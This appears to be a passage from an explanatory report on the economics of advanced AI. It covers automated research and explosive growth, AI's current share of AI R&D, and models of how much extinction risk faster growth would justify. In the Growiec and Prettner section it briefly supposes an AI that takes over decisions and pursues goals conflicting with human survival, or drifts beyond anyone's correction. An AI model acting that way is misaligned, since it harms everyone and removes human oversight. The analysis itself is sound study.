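Imas also considers a version with investment, in which firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at its old level. He considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. In Korinek and Suh's model, people willingly invest 56 percent of output because each machine pays for itself so quickly. The high return depends on someone always wanting more output. If owners wanted nothing more for themselves and nobody else had money to spend, new machines would earn nothing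 and investment would stop.

Imas does not expect this to happen. Automation would probably be gradual, rich people have always found new things to want, and governments would likely act before output began to shrink. A public fund could own shares in companies and pay dividends to every citizen, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does on a small scale. This would give people money to spend without discouraging investment, whereas a tax on AI companies could discourage it. Imas still expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

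## Does automating research make growth explode?

In most of the models above, AI lowers the cost of work that people already know how to do. AI could also do research. If better technology led to more and better AI researchers, growth could speed itself up. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy, but "may not produce it in isolation". Whether growth explodes depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

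### The idea production function

Korinek and colleagues describe research with an equation from the growth models that Paul Romer and Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy. R is research effort, which includes people, equipment and computing, and ν is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort increases the number of ideas found. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the number of ideas. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, but Korinek and colleagues assume they do not.

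The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is above zero if earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biology, and below zero if researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = ν × R^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

If λ is 1, research effort has to rise by 1 − φ percent for every 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas to keep growth from slowing.

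Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled every two years, or about 35 percent a year in logarithms, while research effort grew by about 7 percent a year. By this report's calculation, that makes 1 − φ roughly 0.2 for chips. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − φ at 3.1, which means that each 1 percent rise in TFP increases the research effort needed to keep growth constant by about 3.1 percent.

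Korinek and colleagues convert the 3.1 to 2.86 because they measure research by spending and ideas by their effect on labour productivity. Without AI, research spending in their model grows by 4.8 percent a year. GDP growth accounts for 2 points of this, and research's rising share of GDP accounts for the other 2.8. Ideas then grow by 4.8 ÷ 2.86 = 1.7 percent a year. In such models, which economists call semi-endogenous, research produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows.

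### Helping researchers or replacing them

Suppose AI tools doubled every researcher's output overnight and then stopped improving. The table shows what would happen, using the values above.

| Years after the boost | Growth of ideas | Stock of ideas, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 percent | – |
| 10 | 2.4 percent | +12 percent |
| 20 | 2.1 percent | +18 percent |
| 50 | 1.8 percent | +25 percent |
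| Long run | 1.7 percent | +27 percent |

Growth doubles at first, but the extra discoveries make the next ones harder to find, so growth returns to its old rate. Even a tenfold boost to researchers' productivity would leave the stock of ideas only about 2.2 times as large in the long run as it would otherwise have been. To raise growth permanently by one percentage point, the tools would have to make researchers a further 2.86 percent more productive every year.

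Better AI research could keep improving the tools, but work that no tool can speed up limits the gains, as it does for the lawyer who has to check every review. If such work takes an eighth of a researcher's day, even perfect tools would only roughly double the stock of ideas in the long run.

Replacing researchers removes this limit. AI researchers are capital, so a richer economy can build more of them, whereas the number of human researchers depends on the population. New ideas raise output, part of the output pays for more AI researchers, and they find more ideas. If a 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas leads to e percent more research effort, then:

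strength of feedback = λ × e ÷ (1 − φ)

At a strength of 0.5, a discovery that adds 1 percent to the stock of ideas leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. At a strength of 1, the effects never fade, and a one-off boost to research raises the growth rate permanently. Above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth explodes.

### When would research alone be enough?

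Aghion and colleagues study the case in which machines do all research. If the stock of machines grows roughly in step with ideas, new ideas per year are proportional to A^(1 + φ). When φ is above zero, this leads to a singularity, meaning that the stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date:

years until the singularity = 1 ÷ (φ × current growth rate)

If ideas grow by 2 percent a year, the singularity is 100 years away with φ at 0.5 and 500 years away with φ at 0.1. But a value of 3.1 for 1 − φ means φ is −2.1 for the whole economy, so automated research would not cause a singularity in this version.

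Aghion and colleagues also let machines do only part of the work. Let α be capital's share in production and β its share in research. If λ is 1, growth explodes when the following number is above 1:

strength of feedback = β ÷ [(1 − α) × (1 − φ)]

The 1 − α comes from investment, as in Zeira's model. The table gives this reference's own calculations for 1 − φ = 3.1.

| Capital's share in production | Machines do a third of research | Machines do all research |
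|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 80 percent | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 90 percent | 1.1 | 3.2 |

Automating all research would make growth explode only if capital's share in production rose above 68 percent. It is 40 percent today. On these numbers, automating research matters most in an economy that is already automating much of its ordinary work.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so that cheap machine work can make up for scarce human work. Aghion and colleagues point out that if research tasks complement each other instead, the Baumol effect can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the search for ideas. AI could even slow growth if some steps in research still need people. If AI made new products take customers from older ones faster, firms would earn less from their discoveries and might pay for less human research.

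### Feedback between fields

The figure of 3.1 is an average over the whole economy, but ideas become harder to find at very different rates in different fields. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) therefore model a network of research fields. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when cheaper chips let AI companies run more experiments. Higher output also funds more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

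A simplified example with two fields shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all research on AI software (the algorithms and training methods behind AI systems). How much research it does depends on how good the software is and how cheap the chips are. If 1 percent more research effort eventually improves software by 0.8 percent, this loop has a strength of 0.8, so on its own it would fade.

In chip research, where 1 − φ is about 0.2, 1 percent more effort eventually improves chips by about 5 percent. If AI does 5 percent of that research, 1 percent more AI effort adds 0.05 percent to total effort and improves chips by 0.25 percent. The combined strength is then 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, which is above 1, so progress explodes. The 0.8 is invented, and the example again assumes an elasticity of one between tasks. But it shows how automating a small share of chip research could turn a fading loop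 into an explosive one.

Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The short time is easier to understand given how fast AI software already improves. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of 179 percent. At that rate, the formula for the date of a singularity gives between five and six years for a φ of 0.1, instead of 500. This is a rough illustration, and Davidson and colleagues reached their result differently. Software cannot become infinitely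 efficient, so any explosion would end at some physical limit, and how much AI improved before then would matter more than the date of the singularity.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the software loop may not need help from other fields. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. If so, the first AI systems that could do all of AI development might produce much better ones within months, even without more computing power.

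This comparison may credit researchers with progress that came from their growing supply of computing power. Suppose that in a year algorithms become six times as efficient, while the number of researchers grows by 25 percent and the computing power for experiments grows fourfold. If only researchers are counted, 1 percent more of them improves software by about 8 percent. If researchers and computing power matter equally, increasing both by 1 percent improves software by 2.2 percent, and increasing researchers alone by 1 percent improves it by 1.1 percent. With computing power fixed, the loop's strength is therefore 1.1 instead of 8. Progress would still explode, but a small error in any of these numbers could reverse that conclusion.

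### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the work by Aghion and colleagues, is more sceptical about how much AI can speed up research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he splits research into tasks and asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if AI became better at some of them or took over more of them from people.

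About two thirds of research spending goes to people, and the rest to equipment, buildings and materials. In his main example, where the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, making machines infinitely good at everything they already do in research would make progress only 1 ÷ (2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. If AI could replace only half of those non-human inputs, because research would still require telescopes and centrifuges, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

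AI has a much larger effect when it also takes over tasks from people. The table's middle column is this reference's calculation from Benjamin Jones's formula, which assumes that machines initially do half of all research tasks.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are 10 times as productive | Speed-up if machines are infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
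| 25 percent | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 14 times | 225 times |

However intelligent AI was, it would have to take over about half of the research tasks that people now do to speed up research tenfold. Even millions of brilliant AIs would not be enough if most of those tasks required work in a laboratory.

The elasticity of 0.5 has some support. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median close to 0.5. But their estimates come from differences in the people on research teams, not from improvements in machines. The history of research tools also suggests a low value. AlphaFold, an AI system whose developers won a Nobel Prize, can predict a protein's shape, but this alone has done little to speed up drug development overall.

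AI would speed up research more in some fields than in others. Mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI could make progress in them many times faster. Drug development and particle physics also need experiments that take time and equipment, which limits how much AI could speed them up. The economy combines the results of all these fields, and if they complement each other, the slowest-improving ones in turn limit growth. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

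His results are for the initial speed-up. If AI made research four times as fast and then stopped improving, the economy-wide formula above gives a stock of ideas only about 62 percent larger in the long run. But an increase in growth far short of an explosion could matter a great deal over time. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make people about 50 times as rich as today after 150 years. At 1.8 percent, they would be about 15 times as rich.

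### Why the predictions differ so much

In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches a singularity in about the same time. Both models are semi-endogenous, and Anton Korinek is an author of both.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI affects research only by increasing research spending. That spending is a fixed share of GDP, so when AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, research spending also rises by 32 percent. This would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger, but most of the gain takes decades. By 2030, the stock is growing by 2.0 percent a year instead of 1.7, and it is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

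A direct boost to research would have a much bigger effect. By this reference's calculation, if AI had multiplied effective research effort by ten in mid-2026, the stock of ideas would be about 36 percent larger by the start of 2030. This assumes firms could use each discovery immediately, which is unlikely for discoveries such as new drugs.

The model also has no feedback from research to AI. Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from AI improving itself in their assumptions about future cost savings. The small research effect they find is therefore compatible with rapid self-improvement in AI, which would appear in the model as larger savings on ordinary work. They say the effect is probably a lower bound.

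Davidson and colleagues include the feedback from research progress to further research, and they assume that software research is fully automated. Benjamin Jones's formula also has no upper limit in that case, because no human tasks are left to hold research back. Jones and Davidson's team disagree less about the mathematics than about whether AI will soon be able to do all the work in a field, and whether progress in that field would spread to the rest of the economy.

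Benjamin Jones has the stronger case on the economy as a whole. Even if all of today's software became free, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent, according to the calculation described earlier. Better AI software could add far more by doing other kinds of work, but firms would have to adopt it, and physical tasks would still need people or robots. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which include a loop from research to automation, weak links delay an explosion by decades. The case for an explosion is stronger within AI software, where experiments run on computers and progress is already very fast.

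### How much research does AI do now?

AI companies have automated more of their own research than most. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

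Benjamin Jones's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this could speed up research. If AI took over 26 percent of the tasks that people do in a field, and did them about as well as machines do their existing tasks, progress would be about 20 percent faster. Even if AI were infinitely good at these tasks, progress would be only about 46 percent faster, unless machines also improved at the tasks they already do. Counting work that Claude led as work that people no longer had to do probably makes these figures too high for Anthropic, because its staff also spend time checking the results.

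The rise from under 1 to 26 percent took six months, which supports the view that AI can take over research tasks quickly. The other 74 percent may take longer, since companies would normally hand over the easiest work first. The software explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe depends on AI doing nearly all of the work.

Computing power could still hold AI research back after AI has taken over the human work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to AI's recent progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. This supports the idea that AI can improve a lot without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing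 power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms requires experiments that use it. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, the researchers would soon be waiting for results.

Better choices of experiment would ease this bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn tested such choices in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, and drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

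If the result carried over to a whole laboratory, the same chips would support 2.3 times as much research. Eight tasks are too few to establish this, and some questions about large AI models can only be answered by training one. The trend also cannot continue for long, because doubling every three months means a sixteenfold gain each year, and researchers who kept cutting their computing needs at that rate would run out of experiments to cut.

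All of this evidence concerns research on AI, which is only part of the 3.5 percent of GDP that the United States spends on research. It makes rapid progress in AI seem more likely, but it does not show that drug trials, battery development or building methods are improving faster. On the numbers above, economy-wide growth would explode only if AI also sped up research in many other fields or took over most of the ordinary work of producing goods and services.

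## How much extinction risk would faster growth be worth?

AI that makes people much richer might also kill everyone. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) uses standard economic tools to ask how much of this risk would be worth taking for faster growth. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version.

### A rule for when to stop

Suppose society can switch on an AI system that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but carries a probability δ of human extinction in each year of use. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. Jones assumes, for simplicity, that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) in every later year. If u(c) is the yearly benefit, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero, society should maximise:

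expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by g × c. Each extra dollar is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives:

u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)] = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate (how much less people value the future than the present) cancel out because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

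American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Dividing that by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live gives $250,000 per year of life, or about 6 times average yearly consumption of $40,000. At that value, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk is worth accepting only if it comes with at least 6 percentage points of extra growth.

With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, g ÷ δ is 10, so society should use the system until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never use the system.

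Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the rule, and chose 10 percent growth as a generous assumption about AI's effect. If AI added only 1 percentage point to growth, as some of the forecasts described earlier suggest, the rule would allow a yearly risk of at most 0.17 percent.

### How fast extra consumption loses value

The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they enjoy each year more and each extra dollar matters less to them. How quickly it rises depends on curvature, which also determines how much people save in Korinek and Suh's model. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them with a curvature of 1 (log utility) and a quarter as much with a curvature of 2.

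Under log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln C, where C is consumption relative to today. This value reaches 10 when ln C is 4, which means consumption is 55 times today's level. That ratio is slightly larger than the gap between the United States and the world's poorest countries. At 10 percent growth, consumption takes 40 years to reach that level, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

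With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is 7C − 1, where C is consumption relative to its starting level. This value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 4 percent. With a curvature of 3, it takes 2.4 years and the chance of extinction is 2 percent.

The table shows why the answers are so far apart. It scales utility so that today's level is 6 in both columns.

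| Consumption relative to today | Utility, curvature 1 | Utility, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 |

With a curvature of 2, a person living at the American average already has six sevenths of the most utility that consumption could provide. Log utility, which has a curvature of 1, has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that economists mostly use a curvature above 1. But they estimate curvature from ordinary choices about work, saving and insurance, and nobody has observed how people value consumption at 55 times today's level.

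### Longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Curvature | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
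| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven if the economy otherwise stood still. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

Halving mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of mortality, so a benefit of 1 a year is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 today. With half the mortality, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67. That increase alone would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction, however quickly extra consumption loses value.

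In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in later work, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. With a curvature of 2, these risks are too high if AI only speeds up growth, but acceptable if it also halves mortality. In this model, whether AI would lengthen lives therefore matters more than whether growth is 10 percent or infinite.

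The models in the previous sections give little reason to assume that rapid growth would halve mortality, since drug development would still need slow trials. Medical progress might also come from less dangerous AI, in which case it would not be a reason to accept the larger risk.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

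This would be the right amount only if the money eliminated the risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then face the risk once. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, safety work can eliminate at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half:

remaining risk = 1 percent × [½ + ½ × (½)^X]

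Here X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. With a curvature of 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

He then runs 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it.

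The main result seems inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. By the formula above, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 a person. The spending is still worthwhile in the model because the model appears to count the safety benefits of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. By this report's calculation, counting all ten years of lost consumption would cut the best amount to spend in the main example to zero.

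The case for large spending is much stronger if the risk is higher. At a risk of 5 percent, the low end of the survey's median estimates, spending a year's GDP would buy a reduction worth $125,000 a person. At a risk of 1 percent, smaller budgets could still be worthwhile if the first projects are the most effective. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost $8,500 a person, so it would have to eliminate about a twelfth of that risk to break even. In slides from October 2025, Jones calls $100 billion "easy to justify". That is about $290 for each American, and it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points.

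### Disasters that come later

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, object that AI could turn out to be dangerous long after people adopt it. They break the risk into four steps. AI that can do all human work arrives with probability p₁ and takes over important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human survival from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, they may still go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct, with probability p₄. Then:

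p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If AI is certain to arrive and take over, and p₃ and p₄ are each 10 percent, the total risk is 19 percent. The delayed disaster could take several forms. An AI system might use a definition of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, and stop providing it once technology allows. It might ignore the side effects of growth, or stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

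Growiec and Prettner assume that growth stays at 1.75 percent a year unless AI takes over decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. The table shows how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for 30 percent growth, with a discount rate of 3 percent.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45 percent | 0.001 percent |
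| Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | 42 years after the takeover | 379 years after the takeover |
| Extinction risk that rises with consumption | Acceptable if it rises slowly | Never acceptable |

They consider a curvature of 2 realistic, and conclude that society should not develop such AI unless it is almost completely safe.

The limit of 0.001 percent is thousands of times stricter than Jones's 4.9 percent, even though the curvature is the same and growth is faster. Most of the difference comes from the value placed on life. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, in line with what regulators use. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times this minimum. That would fit if consumption were measured in dollars a year and the minimum were one dollar.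 With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption. By this reference's calculation, their formula would allow a risk of about 8 percent if it started from Jones's value of 6.

The results for log utility are more useful, because the same starting point makes a year of life worth only about 11 years of consumption. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, since at 30 percent growth people would return to today's living standard in about seven years. But it shows that a planner who would accept a 45 percent risk of extinction to develop AI would still give up a lot of consumption to make it safer.

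### Is a constant yearly risk the right form?

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when society switches AI off. Houlden (2024), in a commentary also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, instead lets the economy keep growing by 2 percent a year and spreads the risk over time. In one case, with utility close to logarithmic, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the optimal time to use AI falls from 37 to 15 years.

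The stopping rule changes in two ways. AI now adds only 8 points of growth instead of 10, and extinction would also destroy the growth that would have happened without AI. Under log utility, this reference derives the new rule as:

value of a year of life + (ordinary growth ÷ discount rate) = extra growth from AI ÷ yearly risk

With a discount rate of 4 percent, society stops using AI when the value of a year of life reaches 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, after 15 years and a 14 percent risk of extinction. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the stopping value is 6, which is today's value, so society should never start. Jones's figure of 40 years therefore depends heavily on assuming no growth without AI.

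The risk may also arrive before the benefits. In his 2026 essay, Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but could bring the dangers forward, because damage to one essential part of the economy can cause very large losses. Someone could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory with AI that is superhuman only at software. The ratio g ÷ δ might then be lowest in the first years, and a society that applied the rule year by year would never reach the years of fast growth.

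Waiting could also reduce the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares choosing when to launch a superintelligent system to choosing when to have dangerous surgery. Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, and people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying from other causes each year. If a successful launch would greatly lengthen lives, it is worth waiting about three years, until the risk falls to about 10 percent. After that, waiting another year would save an average of about 2 people in 100 from dying in the launch, but slightly more than 2 in 100 would die from other causes in the meantime.

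Jones says that delay may be best while safety research is still lowering the risk, and that his calculations apply once research can no longer lower it. But Houlden finds that a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5 or 10 percent lowers welfare in most of the cases he tests, because it postpones the faster growth. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk by 10 percent.

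### Future generations and the discount rate

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average, but perhaps 1,400 if superintelligent AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching such an AI would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

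The 97 percent figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and few people would accept that much risk. It assumes that the thousandth year of life counts as much as the next one. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lowers the limit to about 44 percent, by this reference's calculation. Bostrom's fuller models include discounting and the possibility that people value extra years less as their lives get longer, and short delays are still usually best in those models.

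In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström replies that publishing this part first has consequences, because policymakers might act on it.

Giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, a curvature of 2 and unchanged mortality, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent. With an unchanged birth rate and fewer deaths, the population grows faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future puts enormous value on the additional people. In another of Jones's examples, where the number of births each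 year is fixed, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results assume that a larger population is better.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, whether a more patient planner accepts more extinction risk depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Under log utility and 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34 to 88 percent, because survivors keep gaining from growth. With a curvature of 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk. Utility then has an upper limit that people would eventually approach even without AI, so a patient planner would be risking a long future for little gain.

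The case for spending on safety depends less on these questions. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. The main version of Jones's spending model likewise gives future people no weight. Adding one future generation the size of today's population raises recommended spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, although both figures have the accounting problem described above.

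In all these models, extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Each person faces the same risk from a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as from the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than that sum, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

### Who would make the choice?

Jones's planner chooses for an average person, but people who consume more or less than average would choose differently. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. If both got 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the poorer person would want to use AI for about 11 years, and the richer person would not want to use it at all.

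The growth might not benefit everyone equally. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly all the extra income goes to capital owners rather than workers, though extinction would affect both groups equally. People who live on wages would therefore have little reason to accept the risk, unless AI also lengthened their lives or governments shared the gains. Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligent AI.

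In practice, competing firms make many of the decisions. Jones told Gilson (2026) that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose five companies each contribute a fifth of a 1 percent yearly extinction risk. A company that stops gives up all its profits but lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and nearly all of that benefit goes to other people. Growiec and Prettner add that the leaders of AI companies probably mind risk less than most people do. They suggest that log utility may describe what a race would produce, even if higher curvature better describes what people want.

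*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors would accept greater risks than humanity should, even if they care about their own survival. Safer methods may fail to reduce the total risk, because such actors could respond by deploying AGI sooner.

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a discussion of Jones's spending paper, compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion on deflecting asteroids, by a generous estimate. Chevalier calculates that this implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a disaster ten years away. Voters may find small risks hard to judge, or may value preventing extinction less than the sum of the individual lives saved. Most other countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defence and rely on the few that spend more.

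Chevalier expects AI to be harder, because it also brings large and immediate profits. If the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries that need growth more might take greater risks. Jones agrees that companies do not bear all the risk they create. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research and making international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. But he thinks AI may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, since far more people could have access to it.

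## Does faster growth, or replacing people, make catastrophe more likely?

Jones's stopping rule determines how much growth would justify a given yearly extinction risk from AI. But that risk may depend on how fast technology advances and on whether AI helps people or replaces them. In formal models, faster progress can raise or lower the total risk. The arguments that replacing people is more dangerous than helping them are mostly informal.

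### How speed affects the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divide the danger from technology into two kinds. State risk comes from having a technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, could cause a catastrophe in any year they exist. Transition risk comes from developing new technology whose effects nobody knows yet.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology before it can make itself safe. At the normal pace, the stage lasts 20 years and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 percent. If all of this is state risk, meaning it depends only on the current state of technology, moving twice as fast halves the time in danger and lowers the total to 9.5 percent. If no later technology ever makes humanity safe, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Faster progress therefore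 cannot increase the total when all risk is state risk, even if it increases the risk this year.

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk rise with speed:

yearly risk = constant × (speed of progress)^ζ

Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years. The table applies this to the example above.

| How the yearly risk responds to speed | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
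|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0) | 18 percent | 9.5 percent |
| In proportion (ζ = 1) | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| With the square of speed (ζ = 2) | 18 percent | 33 percent |

Jones's models implicitly set ζ at 1, so each advance carries the same risk whether it comes early or late. If all risk is transition risk, stopping forever is safest because humanity never attempts the later advances.

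Both kinds of risk probably exist. If state risk makes up four fifths of the danger in the example, and transition risk with ζ at 2 makes up the rest, doubling the speed lowers the total from 18 to 15 percent, and going faster than that raises it again. If the proportions are reversed, the safest speed is half the normal one. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

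The paper's results rule out permanent stagnation as a route to safety when dangerous technology already exists, but they don't show that AI development is currently slower than the safest pace. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, overstates these results by treating the paper as a general case against slowing down.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Growth could also reduce risk by making people willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with the following hazard function:

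yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

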